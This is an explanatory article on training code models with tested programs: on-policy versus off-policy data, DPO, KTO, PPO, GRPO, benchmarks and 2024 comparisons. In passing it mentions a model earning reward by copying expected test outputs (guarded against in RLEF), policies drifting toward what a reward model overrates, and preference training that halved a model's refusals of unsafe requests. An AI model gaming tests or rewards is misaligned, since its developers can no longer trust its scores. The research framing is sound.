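# Training code models on their own tested programs or on another model's: what the comparisons show

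## How a code model learns from programs that have been run

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from a description of what they should do. Its initial training on a very large body of text and code makes it good at continuing text plausibly. Developers often train it further on programs that have been run. They record which programs passed their tests and which failed, then adjust the model to write more of the passing kind. The tested programs can come from the model itself, another model, or human programmers.

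Researchers call the model's own programs on-policy data and programs from any other source off-policy data. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over programs for a given problem.

### Sampling and testing

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so running the model again on the same problem usually gives a different program. Raising a setting called temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance of being drawn. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI code model. For one mid-sized version, the best temperature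 was 0.2 with a single attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred attempts, because more varied programs make it more likely that at least one works.

Comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it, since two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that a standard text-overlap score often failed to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They instead ran the programs against unit tests, which give a program an input and compare its output with the right answer. Because generated code can be harmful, they ran it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the network and the host computer.

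One of their test problems gives the program a list of whole numbers and requires the sum of the odd numbers that stand in even positions. Positions start from zero, as usual in Python. The problem statement includes three worked examples, which can serve as tests. Suppose a model writes eight programs for it, with these results:

| Program | What it does | [5, 8, 7, 1] (answer: 12) | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] (answer: 9) | [30, 13, 24, 321] (answer: 0) | Label |
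|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loops over even positions, adds the odd numbers | 12 | 9 | 0 | pass |
| B | Keeps every other number, then sums the odd ones | 12 | 9 | 0 | pass |
| C | Checks both conditions in a one-line sum | 12 | 9 | 0 | pass |
| D | Adds every odd number, wherever it stands | 13 | 15 | 334 | fail |
| E | Adds every number in an even position | 12 | 9 | 54 | fail |
| F | Counts positions from one | 1 | 6 | 334 | fail |
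| G | Adds even numbers in even positions | 0 | 0 | 54 | fail |
| H | Has a missing bracket and does not run | error | error | error | fail |

The result of running a program is called execution feedback, and most training methods reduce it to one bit. Under these methods, program E, which passes two tests, receives the same label as program H, which does not run.

The label is wrong when the tests miss a mistake. Without the third test, E would count as a pass, and training would push the model towards a wrong program. Real test sets miss mistakes too. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them but then, in its last line, converted the result to a data type that does not keep order. The program still passed the original tests.

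### From labels to preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two programs for the same problem: a chosen one, which passed, and a rejected one, which failed. If programs A to C pass and D to H fail, they can form fifteen pairs, but developers need not use them all. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random for each mathematics problem with a checkable answer. They skipped problems where the answers were all correct or all incorrect, because these gave no pair.

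Requiring a passing and a failing sample for each pair rules out many batches of samples. Codex's largest version passed the odd-numbers problem with probability 0.17 per sample, so eight independent samples would include both a pass and a failure about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report a pass probability of 0.9 on an easy problem, adding one to every number in a list. For that problem, all eight samples would pass about 43% of the time, leaving no pair. On a harder problem about unscrambling text, the probability was 0.005, and about 96% of batches of eight would contain no pass. Pairs built from a model's own samples therefore come mostly from problems that it sometimes solves.

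### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the most common way of training on such pairs. Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to raise the score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the separate reward model is unnecessary.

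Their argument starts from the policy that would best balance reward against the penalty. It has a known form: the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the ratio between the best policy's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the problem. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, holds that the chance of one response being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In that difference the term for the problem cancels, and what remains can be computed from the two language models alone:

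$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}
$$

- $y_w$ is the chosen program and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to program $y$ when it is shown the problem. It is the product of the probabilities of the program's tokens. $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
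- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.
- $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is positive if program $y$ has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
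- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the tie to the reference model. A larger value holds the model closer.

For the pair in which A is chosen and E is rejected, the model and its frozen copy are identical at the start, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.69. If training then makes A twice as likely as before and E half as likely, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of E, with a weight that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two correctly.

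The loss depends only on how much the two programs' probabilities have changed relative to each other. It would still be 0.63 if A had become half as likely as before and E an eighth as likely, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the passing program has become more likely. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *KTO* that too high a learning rate (the size of each update) can produce this pattern, in which both good and bad outputs become less likely.

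The formula also doesn't depend on who wrote $y_w$ and $y_l$. In their basic recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both from the reference model, but they expected people to also reuse public collections of pairs. When the model that wrote the pairs isn't available, they advise first training the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, so that it matches the data more closely.

### KTO: learning without pairs

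Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs no pairs. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each program, KTO computes the same log-ratio as DPO, between the current model's probability and the reference model's. It then compares this log-ratio with an estimate of how far the current model has drifted from the reference model overall. Training aims to put the log-ratio above this estimate for programs labelled good and below it for programs labelled bad. Making every program more likely doesn't help, because the estimate rises too.

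In practice, this makes unpaired samples usable. All eight programs in the example enter the training data, three as good and five as bad. A problem on which all eight samples failed still contributes eight bad examples, whereas DPO would have to skip it. When the numbers of good and bad examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If a whole dataset had the example's proportions, each passing program would get 1.7 to 2.5 times the weight of a failing one.

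The evidence that KTO can work without paired examples is fairly strong, though it comes from general conversation data rather than tested programs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on only 10% of the good examples still beat its DPO counterpart. When both methods were trained on a general-purpose preference dataset, they performed about equally on code. KTO scored 30.9% on the HumanEval programming benchmark and DPO 30.1%, a gap of about one problem in 164. On a set of mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%.

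### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler than either. It raises the probability of the programs it is given, token by token, without comparing programs or penalizing bad ones. In the example, it would train on A, B and C and discard the other five. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, calls SFT "rejection sampling fine-tuning" when the programs or answers come from the model itself and pass a correctness check.

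Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO repeatedly samples from the current policy, then updates the policy in several passes over the new samples. The updates make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the objective removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion, for example 20%, before the next round of sampling.

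*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a code model using PPO, with a reward of 1 if the final program passed all its tests and −1 if it failed any. The model had up to three attempts at each problem and received the results of a public set of tests between attempts. The reward also depended on private tests, so the model could not earn it by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

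PPO needs a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need this second model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and three of the eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.375. Each passing program scores about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77, so the update makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, much as in DPO.

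### Who wrote the programs, and how often they are collected

"Off-policy" describes where the programs come from and "offline" describes when they are collected, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In offline training, developers collect the programs once, before training begins. In iterative training they collect a new batch for each round, and in online training they collect programs at every step. Any source can be combined with any timing.

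| Source | Offline: once, before training | Iterative: again each round | Online: at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself (on-policy) | DPO, KTO or SFT on one batch of the model's own tested programs | DPO in rounds, each using samples from the latest checkpoint | PPO and GRPO; DPO on pairs sampled from the current model |
| Another model or people (off-policy) | SFT or DPO on a stronger model's programs; SFT on people's contest solutions | A stronger model writes new programs each round for problems the trained model still fails | A stronger model supplies programs at every training step |

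The top left cell is the hardest to classify. A single batch of the model's own programs is on-policy when training starts, because the model being trained is the one that wrote them. But the batch stays fixed as the model changes. If the model soon stops making program D's mistake, the pair A–D remains in the data, and further training on it corrects an error the model no longer makes. *DeepSeekMath* describes the same drift in mathematics, where fresh samples differ little from the initial model's samples at first and differ more later in training. There is no exact point at which a model's old samples become off-policy.

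Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of training updates between one refresh of the sampling model and the next. Refreshing after every update is fully online training, and never refreshing is offline training. They also tried refreshing every 5, 10 and 100 updates, which they called semi-online. By this measure, even PPO trains on slightly stale samples, since it makes several passes over each batch before sampling again.

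The choice of algorithm does not fully determine when the training programs are sampled. DPO began as an offline method, yet Lanchantin and colleagues ran it online without difficulty. PPO and GRPO allow less freedom in timing because both are designed for samples from the current or a very recent policy. An experiment that compares PPO with DPO trained on another model's programs therefore changes the algorithm, the source of the programs and the timing at once, and a difference in the final scores could come from any of them.

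The two programs in a preference pair can also come from different sources. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse a setting where the chosen responses come from a fixed, high-quality set and the model generates new rejected responses during training. For a code model, the chosen program might be a human-written solution and the rejected one the model's own latest failed attempt.

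### Seed-Coder

*Seed-Coder* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a released family of 8-billion-parameter models trained with a combination of these methods. The instruction-following version first went through SFT on about 3 million instruction-response pairs, largely synthetic. It then went through DPO on data that the report calls on-policy. The team picked prompts relevant to code generation and reasoning, sampled hundreds of candidate responses for each, ran the code against unit tests in a sandbox, and formed preference pairs from the results. They focused on difficult examples and produced roughly 20,000 pairs, less than 1% of the number used for SFT.

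The family's reasoning model was trained differently, starting with SFT on thousands of worked solutions from other models, including DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model of the time. This data is off-policy and offline, and the team deliberately kept it small to leave the model room to explore. They then switched to GRPO on the model's own attempts, with 16 attempts per problem at first and 32 later. They also dropped problems that the model solved more than 87.5% of the time.

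### The benchmarks

Experiments on these methods mostly report results on a few public problem sets. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled for a problem passes the problem's tests.

- **HumanEval** consists of 164 Python functions to complete, with 7.7 tests each on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand so that solutions would not already be in the training data.
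- **MBPP**, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, has 974 short Python tasks for beginners, with three tests each. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, set 500 of them aside for testing.
- **HumanEval+** and **MBPP+** keep to the same kind of problem and add many more tests. Liu and colleagues gave HumanEval about 80 times as many, and the scores of the models they tried fell by as much as 19 to 29%, depending on k.
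- **BigCodeBench** has 1,140 tasks that require calls to existing software libraries, 139 of them by the count in *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024). The "Complete" version gives the model structured documentation to work from, and the "Instruct" version a plain-language request.
- **LiveCodeBench** contains self-contained algorithmic problems, as *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes it. Its problems carry dates, which lets developers separate older ones from newer: the Seed-Coder team trained on those collected before August 2024.
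- **APPS** has 10,000 problems from coding competitions and similar sources, half for training and half for testing. Most require a complete program that reads input and prints output.
- **CodeContests** is a harder competition set, with 13,328 training problems, 117 for validation and 165 for testing. Its problems come with public tests, which the contestant sees, and private ones, which decide the result.

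HumanEval is now much less able to distinguish between strong models. The best scores had risen from single digits to over 95% by late 2025, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). HumanEval is still useful for small models, which fail enough of its problems for a change in training to show in their scores.

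## Why the source of the programs might matter

In principle, it should make no difference who wrote the programs in a preference pair. Take two programs for one problem, and suppose that a judge prefers the first with probability $p$. Averaged over many such judgements, the pair adds this amount to the DPO loss:

$$
-p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m), \qquad m=\beta\,[\,s(y_1)-s(y_2)\,]
$$

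As before, $s$ is the log-ratio between the current model's probability and the reference model's. The amount is smallest when $\sigma(m)=p$, which means that the preference implied by the model matches the judge's. If another source made this pair ten times as common, its term would count ten times as much, but the minimum would stay in the same place. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that minimises all these terms together is the one from which the derivation of DPO starts:

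$$
\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)
$$

Here $r$ is the true reward. The formula does not depend on where the pairs came from. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states the result for a general distribution of pairs.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that different training methods would reach the same policy only with full coverage of the possible answers and unlimited computation. No real training run meets these conditions.

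Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that when the data don't cover every possible response, a policy can minimise the DPO loss by getting the relative probabilities right among the responses in the data. It can spread the rest of its probability over the other responses in any way. A code model trained on another model's programs could therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still make its own usual mistake, if no pair contained that mistake.

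The data is also finite, so a model learns little about comparisons that rarely occur. When tests decide which program is better, a passing program always beats a failing one, so $p$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the model separates the two further. Training therefore has to be stopped early. Developers stop after one or a few passes over the data, and the result depends on which programs' probabilities the updates have changed by then.

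### What an update does to the pass rate

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how training uses a pair:

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_l)-s(y_w)\,]\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]
$$

The weight on each pair starts at one half, whatever the source of its programs, because all the log-ratios are zero when training begins. It then shrinks as the model learns to separate the two programs.

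We can see what this does to the pass rate by replacing the neural network with a table that holds one adjustable number, a logit, for each program. A program's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the programs' logits. In this table, a DPO update raises the chosen program's logit, lowers the rejected program's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged.

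Another example uses a new problem with four possible programs, unrelated to the earlier eight. The model often writes A (correct) and B (wrong), but rarely writes C (correct) or D (wrong). The developer got C and D from another model. The starting probabilities are 0.25 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.02 for D, so the model passes 28% of the time.

Now suppose that training on one pair raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected logit by 1. If A is chosen over B, A's share becomes 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 and B's becomes 0.70 ÷ 2.72 = 0.26, before a small rescaling that makes the four probabilities sum to one. The four possible pairs give these results:

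| Training pair | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (correct, foreign) | D (wrong, foreign) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 70% | 3% | 2% | 28% |
| A over B | 69% | 26% | 3% | 2% | 72% |
| C over B | 41% | 42% | 13% | 3% | 54% |
| A over D | 48% | 49% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| C over D | 24% | 67% | 8% | 1% | 32% |

All four updates reduce the loss on their own pair by the same amount, from 0.69 to 0.60 if $\beta$ is 0.1, so a developer who watched only the loss would see no difference between them.

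The pass rates differ because changing a logit multiplies a probability, and the same factor changes a large probability by more than a small one. Lowering only B's logit by 1 would bring the pass rate to 50%, as much as raising only A's would. Lowering only D's would bring it from 28.0% to 28.4%. Lowering the logit of any other failing program that the model would almost never write, such as one a developer made by inserting an artificial bug, would also have little effect.

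Pairing the foreign solution C with the model's own mistake B keeps over half of the improvement. When B loses probability, the other programs gain it in proportion to what they already have, so more than half goes to A, which isn't in the pair. If A had also been wrong, the same update would have made a wrong program more likely.

The pair C over D is the extreme case, where both programs are unlikely. Training on that pair alone could still reach a 72% pass rate, but it would have to move each logit by almost 4. By then the pair's weight in the gradient would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.31, so each further step would achieve less. This is saturation, in which the model learns to tell C from D long before the training has much effect on what it writes.

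Some papers describe the problem as a gradient that vanishes for unlikely answers. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives that as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to the chosen answer's probability becomes very small, and the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability becomes extremely large. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are equal in size, and both shrink as the model widens the gap between the two answers. These gradients aren't already near zero at the start of training merely because another model wrote the pair.

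*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It reports a score for the gap between preference pairs and the base model, where large negative values mean a wide gap. An off-policy dataset built from human feedback averaged −58.5, and two sets of on-policy pairs averaged 12.4 and 45.6. The off-policy scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 147. A large negative score also only predicts that learning will be hard, and doesn't measure how much the model learned.

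### Committing to a likely solution

Later papers often trace the case for on-policy data to Tajwar and colleagues, who use the term "negative gradient" for any part of an update intended to make a response less likely. DPO and PPO both have one, but SFT does not. In PPO, it lowers the probability of responses that score below average.

Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on the direction of the comparison. Let $q$ be the ideal policy and $p$ the current one. Imitating good responses reduces the forward divergence, which is large when $p$ assigns little probability to responses that are likely under $q$. The model must therefore cover every kind of good response. On-policy reinforcement learning reduces the reverse divergence, which is large when $p$ assigns probability to responses that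 are very unlikely under $q$. A model can keep it low by concentrating on a few good responses. Researchers call the forward objective mode-covering and the reverse objective mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

For a table of independent logits, Tajwar and colleagues derive the change that one step makes to each response's log-probability, apart from a constant that is the same for all responses:

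$$
\text{forward: } \eta\,[\,q(y)-p(y)\,] \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]
$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the four-program example, suppose the ideal policy gives A and C 49.5% each and the two wrong programs 0.5% each. With $\eta$ at 1, the forward step raises C's logit by 0.47 and A's by 0.25, since C is further from its target. The reverse step raises A's by 0.98 and C's by 0.18, because it multiplies each program's update by that program's current probability. A code model that gets one attempt per problem needs only one correct program, so strengthening A raises the pass rate faster, though the model loses some variety.

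Tajwar and colleagues prove that DPO's negative gradient has an effect similar to minimising the reverse divergence, although DPO on a fixed dataset does not minimise it. This is because the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to responses the model already favours.

Their experiments suggest that sampling more often from the latest policy helps most when the best answers are unlikely under the starting model. They found this in an artificial problem where the answer was a string of ten tokens and they knew the reward exactly. They found a similar pattern when they trained language models with PPO to hit a target length. Fresher samples worked better when the target was very short answers, which the starting model rarely gave, but made little difference when the target was the average length in the dataset. With DPO, training on the model's own fresh samples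 beat offline DPO when the goal was far from the starting model, and the methods performed about equally when it was near.

For code, this suggests that the most useful problems are those the model solves only occasionally. It has little left to gain on easy problems, and when it never solves a problem, its own samples include no correct program to pair with a failed one. The experiments didn't use tested code, though, and they mainly varied how old the model's samples were, so they provide less evidence about samples that another model wrote.

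### Better samples in each round

The four-program example covers a single round. If the developer samples again, the new batch will be different. Training on C over B, for instance, raises C's probability from 3% to 13%, so a batch of eight samples would include C about 68% of the time instead of 22%.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a theorem in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, and the policy adjusts one weight per feature. Coverage, $C$, compares how much the features vary in the target policy's responses with how much they vary in the sampled ones, using the combination of features for which the samples compare worst. A high $C$ is bad because it means the samples seldom contain the differences the policy needs to learn about.

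Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and the target's after round $k$, and let $n$ be the number of pairs per round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee for the next round is:

$$
r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}
$$

$C(r_k)$ is the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r_k$ of the target. If $n$ is large enough, the policy moves closer to the target, where the coverage is better, so it learns more from the next batch of the same size.

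An offline learner, which samples only from the starting model, needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far away the target can be. With $C$ at 1,000, $R$ at 7 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, that is 100,000 pairs for the offline learner and roughly 5,000 for on-policy DPO. The theorem's constants are large, so only the contrast between these counts is meaningful.

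The proof assumes that the model can represent the target policy, that all its features vary enough under the target, and that each batch exceeds a threshold of about $C$. It also assumes that an exact judge labels the pairs with Bradley–Terry noise, preferring the better response most of the time but not always. Tests give the same verdict on the same program every time, so the advantage may not be the same size for code. On-policy sampling also doesn't solve the problem of a model that starts out very weak, since both kinds of training need around $C$ pairs before the model learns anything useful. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference training as mostly reshaping what the model already produces.

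The offline learner in the theorem trains on the model's own first batch, so the result compares the model's fresh samples with its old ones. If the data comes from a different language model, Kim, Yun and colleagues say that model's coverage should replace the starting model's in the bound, so another model's programs could be worse or better than the model's own. They also construct a very useful form of off-policy data, a fixed set of responses chosen in advance to vary in every relevant way. In their theory, mixing these equally with on-policy samples removes the dependence on coverage and gives the guarantee after only two rounds.

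Their experiments fit the theory, with a smaller gap. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length. The starting model won 32.0% of the time. Training for three passes over its own first batch of samples raised this to 41.3%, and three rounds with fresh samples raised it to 45.4%, so the first batch alone was enough for about 70% of the improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two methods scored 76.5% and 77.3%.

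### What the table leaves out

A real language model has no separate logit for each program. The probability of a hundred-token program is the product of a hundred token probabilities, so it is usually tiny even if the model generated the program itself. The 25% for A makes sense only as the total probability of a large family of programs that solve the problem in much the same way. Training on one of these programs helps the model only if the effect spreads to the rest of the family and to similar problems.

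Neural networks do generalise like this, because all programs share the same parameters. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, and so, noticeably, did a response similar in meaning. The rejected response became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. A foreign program might therefore help more than the table suggests, if it uses an idea that the model can apply in its own programs.

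Generalisation can also do harm. When the same researchers took a step on the whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely. In the table, by contrast, training on one pair always makes the chosen program more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop likelihood displacement and show that even one pair can cause it in a real model. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 during training, and some of the lost probability went to "Yes".

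They attribute this to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. As a language model reads a text, it computes vectors called hidden embeddings, which represent what it has read so far. If the two responses have similar embeddings, training the model to make the rejected one less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. In one test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer certain refusals cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses were most similar prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

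On-policy data could be at a disadvantage here. A model's passing and failing attempts at the same problem may differ in a single condition, whereas programs from different sources probably have less in common. Tajwar and colleagues saw a similar contrast in chat data. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, where the responses come from models of different ability, the chosen responses became more likely. They attribute the difference to UltraFeedback's more distinct responses combined with sufficient model capacity. But both the model and the dataset changed, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

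Under DPO, displacement tends to continue once it begins. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked the chosen responses that had become less likely after one pass over a summarisation dataset. Under DPO, 99.99% of them became even less likely in the second pass, compared with 10.91% under a modified loss.

Training against another model's failing programs also carries a risk. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that rejected responses with very low probability can keep falling throughout training, which may raise the relative probability of other responses. In the table, lowering D's probability only wasted effort, but in a network with shared parameters, it can change the probability of programs that nobody has tested.

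Adding an SFT term can stop the chosen responses' probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term, and the chosen responses' implicit reward (a scaled log-ratio) stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while the rejected responses' fell to −14.2. The study had no run without the term, so it is unclear how far the chosen responses' reward would have fallen otherwise. For a code model, displacement is harmless if the probability moves to other correct programs, and only the pass rate can show whether it has.

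### The quality of the passing program

Pan and colleagues put the emphasis elsewhere. They argue that DPO depends mainly on how good the chosen responses are. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the loss is:

$$
\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)
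$$

When $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the reference model cancels out and the best policy is $\pi_w$, so DPO would only copy the distribution of chosen responses. They also show that, in a simplified setting, keeping the chosen responses fixed while the model generates new rejected ones amounts to SFT on the chosen responses. In their experiments, too, improving the chosen responses consistently raised performance, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

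A stronger model may well write better responses than the model in training, and this difference in quality competes with the on-policy explanation. A chat model's own best answer is often mediocre, and replacing it with an excellent one could help more than the less familiar source hurts.

It's less clear that the argument applies to tested code. If the only measure of quality is whether a program passes, all chosen programs are equally good, whether the student or a stronger model wrote them. A stronger model does have an advantage on problems the student cannot solve. The formula also breaks down when test results are consistent. No program can then be both chosen and rejected, so the ratio is infinite for every passing program and zero for every failing one, and only early stopping keeps the model from that extreme.

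The finding about rejected responses does not contradict the four-program example either. Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected responses. In the example, programs B and D are equally bad but differ in how often the model writes them.

Another rival explanation is the judge that labels the responses. Iterative DPO for chat usually uses a separate preference model to label each new batch, while offline DPO does not. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared the two methods using the same initial dataset and starting models. Iterative DPO performed better, but they attribute part of its advantage to the preference model, which judged new responses more accurately than the DPO-trained policy did. When they used such a model to give the offline data softer labels, performance came close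 to iterative DPO without any new samples.

Code training has no equivalent gap, because the same tests can label programs from any source at any time. Fresh samples may therefore help less in code than they appear to in chat experiments.

### A multilingual comparison

In a multilingual experiment, *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages, on its own responses. The model wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts per language, and a separate reward model scored them. The chosen response had the highest score, and the rejected response had the score closest to two standard deviations below the average. *CROCO* then repeated the procedure, changing only the source of the responses to aya-3B, a smaller model, and tested the results on tasks such as reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

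They describe the difference between the two sources as sharp. But when EuroLLM was trained with DPO on all seven languages together, its own responses raised its scores by an average of only 0.4 points, and aya-3B's responses raised them by only 0.2. In Danish, aya-3B's responses helped more, raising scores by 1.7 points compared with 1.1 for EuroLLM's own.

The source of the responses mattered far more for SFT, which imitates them, than for DPO. SFT on EuroLLM's own highest-scoring responses left its average score unchanged, whereas SFT on aya-3B's lowered it by 6.8 points. DPO may be less sensitive to the source because it learns from the difference between two responses and doesn't have to copy either.

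Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the origin of the responses, not their quality, explains the gap. Their comparison can't establish this because the only outside source was a model a third of EuroLLM's size, whose responses may also have been worse. Separating origin from quality would require an outside source at least as good as the model being trained.

They also compared offline DPO on the model's own responses with online DPO, but only in Danish. Offline training gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept them. Online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more. This is the opposite of what the coverage theory predicts. However, the online runs used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. They think repeated training against an external reward model amplified its errors, because the policy kept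 moving towards whatever the reward model overrated. A good set of tests makes fewer such errors, but online training against incomplete tests carries the same risk.

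## Two 2024 experiments that changed which model wrote the programs

Two early studies tested whether it matters which model wrote the programs used for training. The researchers trained a model on its own tested programs, repeated the training with another model's programs, and compared the pass rates. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) tried four outside sources on each of four models. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) swapped the training data of two models.

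The trained models have around 7 billion parameters, and newer models have since overtaken them. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave several models short tasks that spelled out every rule, such as whether to keep a list's original order when removing duplicates. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which Miao and colleagues had trained in 2024, wrote a correct program 56% of the time, compared with 94% for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size. The strongest systems are further ahead. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software projects, had reached 97% by September 2026, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The size of an effect in the 2024 models is therefore a poor guide to its size in current ones.

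### How PLUM builds its training data

Zhang and colleagues started from public collections of programming instructions that came with solutions but no tests. They ignored those solutions and had GPT-4 write an analysis, a reference solution and tests for each instruction. The tests were assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if an output is wrong.

The researchers kept a set of tests only if GPT-4's own solution passed it. This filter kept 64% of the test sets for OSS-Instruct, which GPT-3.5 wrote; 46% for the Python part of ShareGPT; and 42% for Evol-Instruct, whose instructions are more complicated. Each instruction ended up with three to five tests on average. The filter removes tests that contradict GPT-4's solution, but if GPT-4 misreads a problem the same way when writing the solution and the tests, the two agree and the wrong tests stay in.

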